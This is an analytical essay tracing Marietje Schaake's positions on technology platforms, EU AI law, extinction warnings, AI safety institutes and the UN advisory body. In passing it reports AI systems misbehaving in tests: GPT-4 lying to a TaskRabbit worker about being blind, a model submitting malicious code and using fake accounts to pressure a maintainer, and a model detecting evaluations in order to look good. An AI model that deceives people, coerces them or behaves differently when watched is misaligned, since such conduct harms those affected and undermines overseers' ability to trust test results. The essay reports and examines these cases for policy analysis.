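# Marietje Schaake on technology companies, AI regulation and existential risk, 2009 to 2026

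## 2009 to 2022: from internet freedom to distrust of technology companies

Marietje Schaake (born 1978) is a Dutch liberal politician and writer on technology policy. She sat in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019 for Democrats 66 (D66), part of the Parliament's liberal ALDE group. She then moved to Stanford University, became a columnist for the Financial Times, joined a United Nations advisory body on AI in 2023 and published *The Tech Coup* in 2024. Many people who debate whether AI could end in catastrophe come from computer science or from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced systems under human control. Schaake studied sociology, American studies and new media, and worked in Parliament on trade, foreign affairs and human rights. She therefore approaches AI as a legislator, asking who makes the product, which law binds the maker and who checks that the maker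 complies.

Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, such as the model behind a chatbot. The EU AI Act is the European Union's 2024 law on AI, which sets duties according to how risky a system or model is. An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models, usually without power to block their release. Schaake's early work was about the internet and governments that used it against their own citizens, and did not address any of these topics.

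### Digital freedom and surveillance exports

Her main statement from those years is the Digital Freedom Strategy of 2012, a report on how EU foreign policy should treat the internet. She drafted it and steered it through Parliament as rapporteur. Protesters in the Arab Spring had organised online, and governments had used the same networks to track them. Presenting the report in a debate on 10 December 2012, she said that prisons were filling with dissidents whose phones and internet accounts the authorities had compromised (European Parliament, *Een strategie voor digitale vrijheid in het buitenlandbeleid van de EU*, 2012). Some of the tools came from European companies.

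Members adopted the strategy the next day by 630 votes to 25, with 13 abstentions, according to Parltrack, a website that tracks parliamentary files. The European Parliament's *A digital freedom strategy in EU foreign policy* (2012) urged the Commission to stop the “digital arms trade”. It called for a ban, decided case by case, on exports of repressive technology to authoritarian regimes. It classed certain jamming, interception and monitoring products as “single-use”, unlike the “dual-use” goods of export law, which have both civilian and military uses. It also asked for a regularly updated list of countries that could not buy these single-use products. Companies bidding for public contracts in the EU would have to assess the human rights effects of their products from the research stage onwards. Those that took part in repression abroad would lose access to such contracts.

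The text presents repressive states as the threat. Some paragraphs describe European companies as suppliers to those states, and others describe them as victims. Members wanted the EU to support companies that foreign governments press to delete users' posts or hand over personal data. They were wary of regulation at home, writing that more government involvement “hampers the open and unrestricted nature of the internet”. Schaake had told the plenary much the same: “I am not suggesting over-regulation – that would hurt the open Internet”.

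A few lines touch on themes of her later work. Parliament objected to making internet providers police the network, and it did not want “a few large business and government players” to overrule small firms and users in internet governance. Her later book is about companies taking over the functions of government, whereas in 2012 the worry about policing was that governments were pushing such a function onto companies. Some paragraphs may not be hers, since the Greens/EFA group said after the vote that it had contributed “a number of very important amendments” to the text.

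The resolution was not binding. In the debate, Jaroslav Paška, a Slovak member, doubted that its central measure, technical embargoes, would stop a country such as China from running its networks as it liked, and he preferred persuasion. The Commission welcomed the report and promised guidelines on human rights for technology companies by the end of April 2013. In November 2013 Schaake started a public campaign for export controls. She wrote in a piece for Boing Boing (2013) that Parliament had voted for legislative curbs in October 2012, but that the Commission and the member states were unwilling to act on them.

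Binding rules took until 2021. After the Commission proposed a new regulation on dual-use exports in 2016, Schaake proposed 111 amendments, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Marietje SCHAAKE related to 2016/0295(COD)*. One added “cyber-surveillance technologies” to the law's title. Another described them as a new category of goods that had been used to interfere directly with human rights. An official European Parliament summary shows that the trade committee also supported extending the regulation to surveillance tools. On 17 January 2018 the plenary backed the bill by 571 votes to 29, with 29 abstentions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *MEPs approve export controls tailored to stop government surveillance*. The technology industry objected that the draft defined human rights too broadly and that a seller could hardly guarantee that no buyer would misuse a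 product.

Schaake had left Parliament by the time it and the governments agreed on the final text, which was more modest than the ban in the 2012 resolution. According to the European Parliament's *Parliament agrees to new EU export rules on dual use items*, the regulation created an EU list with stricter controls on certain surveillance tools, and new reporting duties for member states. Under the terms in the European Parliament's *Control of exports, brokering, technical assistance, transit and transfer of dual-use items*, an exporter of tools outside that list needs a licence once a national authority has given notice of a possible problem with their use. Throughout the work on these export rules, the concern was that governments would abuse the tools companies sold them.

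### Net neutrality

In the 2014 debate over net neutrality, Schaake saw companies themselves as the threat, though these were telephone and cable companies. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers treat all traffic alike, regardless of its sender or content. The Commission had proposed a telecoms law that would let providers sell faster "specialised services", such as video on demand, alongside ordinary access. Parliament's industry committee supported this on 18 March 2014. According to MLex's summary, *Marietje Schaake statement on Telecom Single Market vote* (2014), Schaake objected the same day that the text did not protect consumers from abuse by powerful internet providers.

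She then tabled amendments to tighten the definitions. The French campaign group La Quadrature du Net, in *Net Neutrality Vote In EU Parliament* (2014), credited the amendments it favoured to four political groups, including the liberals. On 3 April the plenary overturned the committee's position. According to *MEPs back net neutrality*, a report by the news site EUobserver, the new text allowed providers to offer specialised services only if these did not harm the availability or quality of ordinary internet access. Providers could block or slow traffic only to enforce a court order, protect network security or relieve congestion. The report also cites regulators' evidence from 2012 that restrictions on services such as Skype affected around one in five fixed lines and over one in three mobile users.

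The final vote was 534 to 25, with 58 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Open internet access* (2014). The margin overstates the agreement on neutrality, because members were voting on the whole telecoms package, including the popular abolition of roaming charges. Neelie Kroes, the commissioner in charge, had urged them to regulate specialised services without in effect banning them, arguing that these services drove investment. The cable industry's lobby group said the text risked becoming a law against innovation and consumer choice.

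When the Stanford Cyber Policy Center announced Schaake's appointment in 2019, it said she had “initiated the net neutrality law now in effect throughout Europe”. This is generous, since the Commission drafted the law and her part was to toughen it in Parliament's first reading, before talks with national governments.

In 2014 Schaake defended net neutrality on competition grounds, arguing that clear rules would keep the market open for newcomers and their users. Five years later she listed it among the regulations from which Facebook, Google and their peers had also profited while resisting regulation of themselves.

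### The turn toward the platforms

By 2018 she had shifted her attention from the firms that carry internet traffic to the firms that rank and recommend what people see. The Guardian published her article “Algorithms have become so powerful we need a robust, Europe-wide response” on 4 April 2018, and Bloomberg published “Beware of tech companies playing government” on 17 January 2019. The second headline already contains the idea of her later book, that companies are taking on the role of public authorities.

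She explained her reasoning at length in an interview that the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, published in February 2019, in her last months as a member of the European Parliament. She said democracies had made "a big mistake" by taking so long to set rules for the internet. Companies, she said, had won exemptions from liability for what users post, in both American and European law, and responded to almost every new proposal by offering to regulate themselves. She called the result a "law of the jungle" in which "profit is much more important than the public good". When asked whether she saw a conflict between big technology companies and democracy, she said there was one between "Big Tech with certain business models and democracy".

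The business model she meant was advertising that depends on keeping people online. She said ranking systems promote sensational material, so clicking on one such item leads to a more sensational one. Her examples were conspiracy theories near the top of search results, a measles outbreak after false claims about vaccines, and cancer patients who came to their doctors with unproven treatments from the web. She doubted that companies that adjusted their algorithms every day to sell advertising could not tell when such material was rising.

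Her interviewer asked whether too much regulation so early might backfire. “I don’t think there is a risk of too much regulation,” she answered. “There is a risk of poorly drafted regulation.” This answer shows most clearly how far she had moved since her speech of December 2012. But she kept her older commitments. She opposed automatic filters for uploaded material because they endangered free expression and only big companies could afford them. She also still saw authoritarian states as a danger, and argued that if democracies failed to write rules, China's model of a closed, state-run internet would spread.

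In the interview, Schaake treated AI as one more case of unaccountable technology. She mentioned Amazon's hiring algorithm, which favoured men, and the possible need to ban facial recognition. She also remarked that even the people who write machine-learning code “don’t know exactly” what it will produce. AI safety researchers start from the same observation when they warn that people could lose control of advanced systems. Schaake instead concluded that technology companies needed oversight, because when a platform told her that it had changed its algorithm, she could not check whether this was true. She did not discuss AI escaping its makers' control, and focused on using law to hold the makers accountable.

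In February 2020 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, came to Brussels to discuss the European Commission's plans for AI and data. Schaake responded in the Financial Times that technology bosses who asked for regulation did not need to wait for it. They controlled their own platforms, she argued, and could immediately bring their terms of use into line with human rights and the rule of law “instead of playing government”, the phrase from the Bloomberg headline a year earlier. John Naughton relayed her response in *If tech companies think they’re states*, on his blog Memex.

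### Stanford and the draft AI Act

Schaake lost the contest to lead D66's list for the 2019 European elections and did not stand again. That autumn she became the first international policy director of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center and the first international policy fellow of its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, almost two years after she left Parliament, so she never voted on the law and influenced it from outside Parliament.

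Sources differ on Schaake's current title. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Marietje Schaake* lists her as “Non-Resident Fellow” at the center, her former base, and “Fellow” at HAI. Stanford HAI's *Marietje Schaake* uses “International Policy Fellow” at the top and “Fellow” in the biography. The World Economic Forum's *Marietje Schaake* lists the fellowships together with the directorship, which dates from 2019. Stanford's current pages no longer give the directorship as her title, so “non-resident fellow” is the better description now.

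Schaake's first substantial work on AI law was *Input on the European Commission White Paper “On Artificial Intelligence”* (Schaake, Appel and colleagues, 2020), a response on behalf of a group of Stanford students and staff to the Commission's February 2020 paper on its approach to regulating AI. She led the group, but 22 other people signed the response, and according to the covering letter each had different priorities. The group proposed that governments certify high-risk applications before use and that independent auditors check the rest. They also wanted regulators to grade harms more finely, so that a threat to life would not be in the same class as a breach of privacy.

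The group criticised the Commission for leaving out military AI, even though many systems have both military and civilian uses, and for ignoring what happens to European AI after export. Their example was facial recognition that a democracy sells and an autocracy uses for surveillance, which is similar to the concerns in the Digital Freedom Strategy. In a chapter on “unknown risks”, they discussed people's tendency to trust machines too much and the failures that might arise when several AI systems operate in the same place.

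One sentence in that chapter comes close to a central concern of AI safety researchers, that a capable system might reach its target by means nobody wanted. The group wrote that no EU body could ensure that a system “won’t deduce a more efficient way to achieve its goals” than its description covered. Schaake and her colleagues took this only as a reason to put a public body in charge of keeping up with the technology, and did not ask how bad the outcome could be.

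After the Commission published its draft law, Schaake explained it to American readers in a short brief, *The European Commission’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The brief is mostly descriptive, and Stanford HAI labels it an explainer. The draft sorted AI by use. It banned four practices, including social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. It set conditions for high-risk uses in fields such as hiring, credit, policing and border control, and left most other systems alone. Developers of most high-risk systems would carry out the required assessment themselves before sale, and would have to keep monitoring the product afterwards.

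Schaake gave the proposal measured praise. She called it “a first step toward devising a more responsible framework”, expected it to set standards beyond Europe as the EU's privacy law had done, and saw a “golden opportunity” for the EU and the United States to align their rules. Most of the objections she reported were other people's. Some critics thought the definition of AI was so broad that companies might find loopholes in it, and the EU's data protection supervisor was among those who criticised the police exceptions. The one reservation she raised herself concerned technical standards. Regulators would presume that a system built to official European standards met the law, which gave influence to the organisations that write standards. She warned that these bodies had become channels of economic and political power. This is the kind of point a trade politician would make, and it is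 also an early instance of her concern that private bodies end up deciding what a public law means.

The harms in the brief had already happened: the 2010 stock market "flash crash" and the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Michigan. The brief does not discuss human extinction or general-purpose models, which had no obvious place in a law that classified AI by its use. Neither omission was unusual in writing on European AI policy in June 2021, 17 months before ChatGPT was released.

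In July 2021 Schaake wrote an opinion article calling Pegasus, the spyware that governments had bought to hack phones, a threat to democracy. In 2022 she joined other Stanford scholars in proposing a Multilateral AI Research Institute, where like-minded countries would pool research. In July of that year she published a working paper, “Governing artificial intelligence in the public interest”.

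## 2023 and 2024: extinction warnings, Financial Times columns and AI safety institutes

Six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some of the best-known people in AI were warning that the technology could end in catastrophe. Elon Musk joined AI experts and industry figures in calling for a six-month pause in development. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's systems, left Google at the start of May 2023 to speak freely about their dangers. At the end of that month Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Schaake, then working at Stanford and advising European Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager, answered these warnings mainly in the Financial Times. She wanted to know what rules those giving them had in mind and who would write the rules.

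### Company heads and the rules

*Regulating AI will put companies and governments at loggerheads*, a column Schaake published that week and Today in the Markets reposted, opened with Hinton's resignation. She neither endorsed nor disputed his fears, but she sharply criticized the pause letter, whose signatories wanted policymakers to put rules in place, presumably within the six-month pause. “Clearly they have never experienced a democratic legislative process,” she wrote. She also saw little use in questioning AI executives under oath, because hearings with Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai had not changed their companies' business models.

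She said the danger was that “companies run the show”. Only the biggest firms had the data and computing power to develop such systems, and even Stanford could not match its neighbours in Silicon Valley, so the workings of the models stayed secret. She wanted lawmakers to be able to see inside the models, and she wanted rules that would still work for the next generation of technology. She suggested that developers log what happened when they adjusted a system's settings. Such logs would have addressed her 2019 complaint that she could not check what a platform told her about its algorithm.

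She addressed the extinction statement in *We need to keep CEOs away from AI regulation*. She asked readers to imagine the head of JPMorgan telling Congress that finance was too complex for lawmakers, so banks should decide for themselves how to prevent money laundering. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had argued that governments lack the expertise to regulate AI. Schaake replied that lawmakers are not experts in farming or medicine either, yet they regulate both.

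Her main objection was that the signatories presented themselves as powerless when they could slow or pause their own work, which virtually none had done. She wrote that perhaps shaping how people think about guardrails “is the actual goal”. Her best evidence was Altman's conduct. A few days after welcoming regulation before Congress, he threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe because of regulation there, then promised to open an office there when European regulators reacted badly.

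The example shows that Altman's support for regulation depended on the specific rules, but it is weaker evidence about why he and others warned of extinction. A developer who thinks the technology is dangerous, and expects rivals to build it anyway, has reason both to keep working and to ask for rules that bind everyone. Schaake did not discuss that possibility. Her explanation also does not fit Hinton, who had given up his position at a technology company to issue his warning. Even if the warnings served the interests of the people who gave them, they could still be correct.

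Company heads have since asked for more than they did in 2023. In “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2” (November 2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though smaller-scale research continued. Axios reported in “AI leaders beg” (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan “regulatory capture”, a term for rules that end up serving the industry they are supposed to control.

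Sacks's objection has some merit. Large developers can absorb the cost of compulsory assessments more easily than newcomers can, and whoever drafts the first proposal has an advantage in shaping the law. Amodei was also not alone in wanting a say. According to CEPA, an American think tank on European affairs, Altman has called for a US-led forum to set standards, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports an American standards body. Schaake had warned in 2021 about the influence of such organisations. But a company that wanted only to look responsible would hardly need to offer the government a veto over its own training runs, which goes further than anything Schaake asked for in these two columns. The delay, though short, also weakens her remark that the people sounding the alarm had not changed their own behaviour.

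Sacks and Schaake are both suspicious of company heads who ask for regulation. Sacks criticized Amodei's plan on that ground. In 2023, Schaake gave the same suspicion as a reason for legislators to write binding rules themselves, drawing on independent research.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Schaake's fullest statement on extinction is in Dutch, in a conversation with the historian Maarten van Rossem titled *AI bedreigt de democratie* ("AI threatens democracy"). It appeared in the third issue of 2023 of his magazine, *Maarten!*, and online on 14 December that year. Van Rossem told her that he had lived for years with the fear of nuclear war and now, if he believed the newspapers, had to fear AI, and he asked her how bad it was.

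Schaake described two camps of experts. One sketches the end of humanity, and the other wants to avoid alarmism and look mainly at what people already know about the effects of algorithms and mass data collection. She called these the extremes of a spectrum and added that almost nobody thinks there is no reason to worry. When van Rossem asked for her own estimate, she said that she did not belong to the “alarmist school” that fears doomsday. She then moved at once to what troubled her more, and her reasoning across the interview runs roughly as follows:

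1. A few companies hold all the information about the largest and most widely used algorithms.
2. Independent scientists therefore cannot verify what people say about these systems, and that includes alarming claims from eminent experts.
3. The specialists who do speak have differing interests, and each of them naturally puts forward their own expertise.
4. A few hundred experts and company employees thus dominate a debate that concerns everyone.

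She concluded that the biggest problem is how much knowledge and governing power the companies have, and that the world needs independent global oversight of AI.

Schaake did not say that the risk is small, and none of these steps implies that it is. A claim that outsiders cannot verify may still be true, and the secrecy she objected to could just as well hide evidence of danger. It would also prevent anyone from confirming a company's assurance that its model is safe. She was describing her own outlook when she distanced herself from the alarmist school, and she gave van Rossem no separate reason for it.

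Her remedy would settle only part of the dispute. Scientists with access to the models could test whether a current system deceives people or evades restrictions, but forecasts of extinction are mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. Independent testing could still show whether the warning signs are appearing, which is evidence the public lacked in 2023.

Schaake gave a fair account of the fear that a system may pursue its goal so single-mindedly that it ignores considerations any person would take into account. Her example was a self-driving car that must never hit a child and so runs over seven adults. The Stanford response she led in 2020 had left a similar problem to a supervisory body. Now she connected this problem to AI safety researchers' question of whether the technology could escape its makers' control.

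Her other example was a test in which an AI system faced a captcha, the picture puzzle websites use to keep out machines. She said the system realised it was not human, went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and advertised for help because it could not see well. She said it did this by itself, with no instructions except to get from A to B.

OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, the safety document it published with the model in March 2023, describes a more deliberate experiment. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, had connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, and was investigating whether it could make money and copy itself. The model messaged a TaskRabbit worker, and claimed a vision impairment only after the worker asked whether it was a robot. Later in 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell went through the testers' fuller account and pointed out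 that a human had suggested TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model. The model did come up with the lie itself, but Schaake's version makes it look much more independent than it was. Most people knew the story from OpenAI's own document, so in retelling it Schaake showed the kind of dependence she was complaining about.

She cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, as an example of harm that had already happened. She blamed such failures partly on a government that trusts algorithms more or less blindly. She said that voters eventually hold the responsible politicians to account, but the companies hardly suffer. She also supported a Stanford proposal for a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which would give researchers the data and computing power to build large models themselves.

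The Stanford Cyber Policy Center lists among Schaake's publications an October 2023 commentary whose title repeats the demand for access, “There can be no AI regulation without corporate transparency”. Another Stanford group has measured corporate transparency since 2023. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time, on 100 indicators. Scores fell, but several indicators had also become stricter, so the drop alone does not prove that companies had become more secretive. The index also shows how close the outside experts are to the companies they study. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) disclose this in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and add that they had finalised all the scores by then.

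### Foundation models and the distraction argument

Schaake was suspicious of the warnings but still supported rules for the most powerful models. In May 2023 she noted that the draft AI Act, which focused on how people use AI, left out generative systems such as ChatGPT. In *The route to AI regulation is fraught*, reposted by Today in the Markets, she argued for closing this gap that December, as negotiators met for what they expected to be the last round of talks on the law. France, Germany and Italy were resisting rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. They feared their own young AI companies would never catch up with the American giants. Schaake found the wish for domestic AI understandable but thought the three governments were “still wrong”.

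She argued that an undetected flaw in one foundation model can spread to thousands of businesses that build on it, and that these businesses cannot fairly be held responsible for a product somebody else made. She said it was cheaper to supervise a few powerful developers at the source, and almost impossible to untangle the data, models and adjustments afterwards. She favoured a tiered system, in which duties grow with a model's impact and smaller companies have room to develop before the rules reach them. This proposal also addresses the charge, made three years later, that safety rules protect incumbents.

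The column lists market concentration, loss of privacy and safety among the matters that nobody would independently scrutinise if companies regulated themselves. It does not mention extinction, but in practice Schaake was now defending duties that apply to a model before anyone knows how people will use it. People who worry about loss of control wanted the same duties for different reasons. In another Financial Times column on the AI Act, she questioned whether the law's label for generative AI “does justice to risks of bias in the underlying data sets”. The blogger Alec Muffett quoted the line and ridiculed the idea of judging whether an AI is legal by its education.

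In the June 2023 column about company heads, she had also raised what people in the field call the distraction argument, that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI does now. She attributed it to “critics”, who say that a focus on existential risk overshadows work against discrimination and bias. She plainly found the point useful against the signatories but did not assert it as her own view.

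The argument assumes that attention is limited and that concern about extinction takes it away from discrimination. The AI Act does not support this assumption, since negotiators added rules for general-purpose models and kept those for hiring software and other sensitive uses. According to Fortune (2026), the team the EU presented in July 2026 to enforce the law had tasks ranging from fake photos and sexually explicit material to cyber threats against public infrastructure.

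If fear of catastrophe had been crowding out work on bias, that work should have gained when governments lost interest in safety. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, observes that the word "safety" does not appear in the G7 governments' 2025 statement on AI. The statement concentrates on AI's benefits and opportunities. But one law and one statement are weak evidence. The Commission had proposed its rules on hiring and policing two years before the extinction statement, and a legislature that started from nothing in 2023 might have been easier to distract.

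Schaake later stopped setting the two concerns against each other. In an interview with Farsight after Trump returned to office, she asked for rules on short-term risks such as discrimination and on “long-term risks like breakaway AI systems”. She cited warnings about the end of humanity from the heads of the major companies themselves, although in 2023 she had advised lawmakers never to take such people's words at face value.

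### AI safety institutes

In *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, Kore and Dhawan trace the idea of an AI safety institute to the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. By the spring of 2024, Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada had each announced one. Schaake responded at the end of April with *Military is the missing word in AI safety discussions*, which Today in the Markets reposted.

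She thought it remarkable that none of these bodies governed military AI, the area where people were already dying. Her main example was Lavender, a program the Israeli army used to flag suspected militants in Gaza as targets. The Israeli magazine +972 had reported that Lavender identified tens of thousands of people, and the army denied parts of the report. Schaake blamed governments, which she wrote had let the sector “escape their oversight”, more than arms start-ups or their investors. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and President Biden's executive order on AI had similar exceptions. More than 100 countries were interested in a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons, but Russia, the United States, Britain and Israel opposed a binding text.

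In *AI and war*, a video for the news outlet GZERO, she asked governments to widen the meaning of AI safety to include binding rules on military use. She wanted to keep human control over military operations, because without it courts cannot hold anyone responsible. As a member of the UN advisory body on AI, she suggested that the body could recommend banning the riskiest uses. She had been making this demand since the Stanford response of 2020.

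So her complaint was that the institutes lacked authority over armies and intelligence services. They also lacked the power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous civilian model, but she did not ask for that in either the column or the video. Her complaint slightly overstates their role, because they did not govern civilian AI either. A survey of their international network by the Centre for Future Generations shows bodies set up for research and testing. Singapore's institute evaluates models and works on safer design, and France's develops new tests and runs regular evaluation campaigns.

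Some experts do not want such institutes to regulate. The Tony Blair Institute has argued that the government should make the British one an independent technical body at arm's length, without regulatory powers, because such powers would threaten its standing as a trusted adviser. But a body without powers needs the companies' permission to test their models. In the spring of 2024, people close to the matter told Politico that OpenAI and Meta had not let the British institute test the new models they were about to release.

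The institute published its first results that May. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* reports that the institute had examined five language models. None could carry out longer, more complex tasks without human supervision, and simple tricks got past the safeguards of all five. This independent evidence favoured, at the time, the less alarmed of Schaake's two camps on the question that had divided them. But the institute did not name the models, so a reader could not use the results to hold any company to its promises.

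Since then the British institute has changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* cautioned that a body concerned only with misuse would be like an aviation inspector who checks the pilot and ignores the aircraft. The institute has not limited its work to misuse. In "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (October 2026), it described a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards, and the institute says that no harm resulted.

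In 2023 Schaake had to rely on the captcha story to show a system doing something its makers had not foreseen. Here a public body named the model, published its own findings and explained the test conditions. That is close to the independent verification she asked for, but such verification is becoming harder. In “How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor” (December 2026), the institute reported that an early version of the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behaviour when a model suspects it is being tested is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

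In the United States, by contrast, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which succeeded the American safety institute, evaluates models. Since June 2026 the government has also run what CEPA describes as a classified benchmarking process. A former head of the national AI office under Biden wrote in *How to close AI's accountability loophole*, published by FT中文网, that the White House had scrapped an order to standardise safety tests before release. Classified testing means the American government doesn't have to rely on companies' own claims, but it does little for the independent scientists and public debate that Schaake had in mind, because it gives only a few officials access to what a few companies know. CEPA notes that other governments do not want to depend on these assessments either.

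The European Union is the exception because its enforcement team can apply a law that binds the companies, including American ones, although that law exempts military AI.

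## 2023 to 2026: the UN advisory body and the EU Code of Practice

While writing these columns, Schaake also joined two groups that drafted texts for governments and companies to use. From October 2023 she advised the United Nations on how the world should govern AI. From the autumn of 2024 she led part of the work on the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how makers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Both texts cover loss of human control in more detail than her columns, but both have many authors.

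### The UN advisory body

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, announced the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence on 26 October 2023. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the body had 12 months to analyse the international governance of AI and make recommendations. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. Schaake was a member and sat on its executive committee, as Project Syndicate noted in a March 2024 interview with her.

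The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, as one of the two co-chairs. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was a member. Earlier in 2023 Schaake had urged lawmakers to keep company heads away from AI regulation. The advisory body wrote no law, so her seat did not contradict that advice. But she had also suspected company heads of wanting to shape how people think about guardrails, and a UN report is a good way to do that.

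Project Syndicate asked Schaake (2024) what message she had been stressing in the body's meetings. She spoke of giving the UN Charter new meaning and of the interests of people in the Global South, whom technology policy too often ignores. She said some countries can concentrate on regulation and investment, while developing countries worry more about access and inclusion. She did not mention extreme risks in her answer.

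In December 2023, two months after Schaake's appointment, *Foreign Affairs* published her essay “The Premature Quest for International AI Cooperation”, whose title seems at odds with the job. The opening, which OODA Loop's *The Premature Quest for International AI Cooperation* reproduces, lists that autumn's initiatives, from the G7's nonbinding code for developers to the EU's political agreement on the AI Act, and mentions an “urgent need for government regulation”. The same month, *Maarten!* put online the interview in which she called for independent global oversight of AI. The two positions are compatible if she meant that states should first have their own laws to coordinate, which would fit her long preference for binding rules over voluntary promises. The title also fits the UN report she later helped to write, which recommended that governments share evidence and talk to each other,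 but not yet that they accept common limits.

The advisory body published an interim report on 21 December 2023, less than two months after it was formed. The United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023) describes the report's main proposal as seven functions for international governance, including scanning the horizon for risks. The members also set out five principles, including that AI must serve the public interest and that its governance should rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* observed that competing efforts in those months mostly did not refer explicitly to global norms.

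### The seven recommendations

The final report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), followed in September. Its members had found that 118 countries took part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven rich countries took part in all of them. They made seven recommendations:

1. An international scientific panel would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on its uses for development, and extra reports when new dangers appeared.
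2. Governments, companies and civil society would hold a policy dialogue twice a year, where they could voluntarily share information about AI incidents that had overwhelmed a state's own agencies.
3. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and technical standards. The members counted 117 AI standards by mid-2024, but no agreed meaning for words such as “safety” and “fairness”.
4. A network of training centres would offer expertise, computing power and data to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs.
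5. A global fund would help countries that cannot afford these things. None of the 100 leading computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country.
6. A global data framework would set common principles for the origin and use of training data, with model contracts for sharing it across borders.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other six and advise the Secretary-General.

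The scientific panel comes closest to what Schaake had asked for in her own name. In 2023 she complained that outsiders could not verify what companies and their experts said about AI. The members wanted the panel to reduce this imbalance of information, but they gave it no power to demand anything from a company. The standards exchange relates to her 2021 warning about the political power of standards bodies. It would bring those bodies together with technology companies, but also with civil society and members of the scientific panel.

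The report partly matches her position on military AI. The members wrote that machines should not make decisions to kill, and they urged states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. They wanted "clear red lines" against uses such as letting AI select and attack targets by itself. These points appear in a separate box, and none of the seven recommendations concerns weapons. The proposed AI office was to concentrate on civilian uses.

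The report's passages on responsibility sound most like Schaake. The members warned that “ever-fewer individuals end up being held accountable” for harm from their decisions to automate. They also objected to the concentration of wealth and decision-making in a few companies.

### Extreme risks and the decision against an agency

The report mentions extinction among the fears people raised in the consultations. A footnote refers to the 2023 extinction statement, which Schaake had criticised in the Financial Times. “We do not know whether the utopian or dystopian future is more likely,” the members wrote, and chose to concentrate on near-term risks and opportunities. The report does not take a side, but when Schaake described a similar pair of camps in *Maarten!*, she had placed herself outside the “alarmist school”.

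An expert poll supported the choice. In May 2024 the UN's technology envoy asked 348 AI experts in 68 countries how concerned they were that various harms would become much more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. Of these experts, 78% were concerned or very concerned about damage to information, 75% about states using AI in armed conflict, and 74% about inequality arising from control of the technology. Fewer than half were as concerned about unintended actions by autonomous systems, the category that included loss of human control.

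These answers cover a period that ended in late 2025. An expert who expected uncontrollable systems by 2030 could have had little worry about the next 18 months. The poll is therefore good evidence of what experts thought governments should deal with first, but not of the chance of a later catastrophe.

Under its terms of reference, the UN AI Advisory Body also had to consider a new international agency for AI, but it decided against recommending one for the time being. It said the consultations had not produced a convincing case for an agency that could monitor states and enforce rules, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. The members also wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within a year.

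They found the popular comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, unconvincing. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build, hard to hide, and require particular materials, many of them under state control. Companies as well as states hold the most powerful AI, and turning it into a weapon may not be expensive or hard to hide. These differences would make inspectors' jobs harder, which is a reason to doubt that such an agency would work for AI, but they do not make the danger smaller.

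The members recognised a weakness in their own position, writing that AI systems are so fast and opaque that a response begun after a threat has emerged may come too late. They proposed that the scientific panel keep watch, and listed developments that could justify starting formal talks on an agency: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of “superintelligence”. An agency might investigate incidents, coordinate emergency responses and verify that states meet their obligations. But the report did not define how strong the evidence would have to be to start talks, and it left that decision to governments.

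It is impossible to tell how far Schaake agreed with any of this. The report describes itself as a “majority consensus”, and no member had to endorse every point.

### What the UN has set up since

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, almost a year after the advisory body's report. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* traces the idea for the panel to the advisory body. Guterres proposed 40 experts to serve on it. The policy dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

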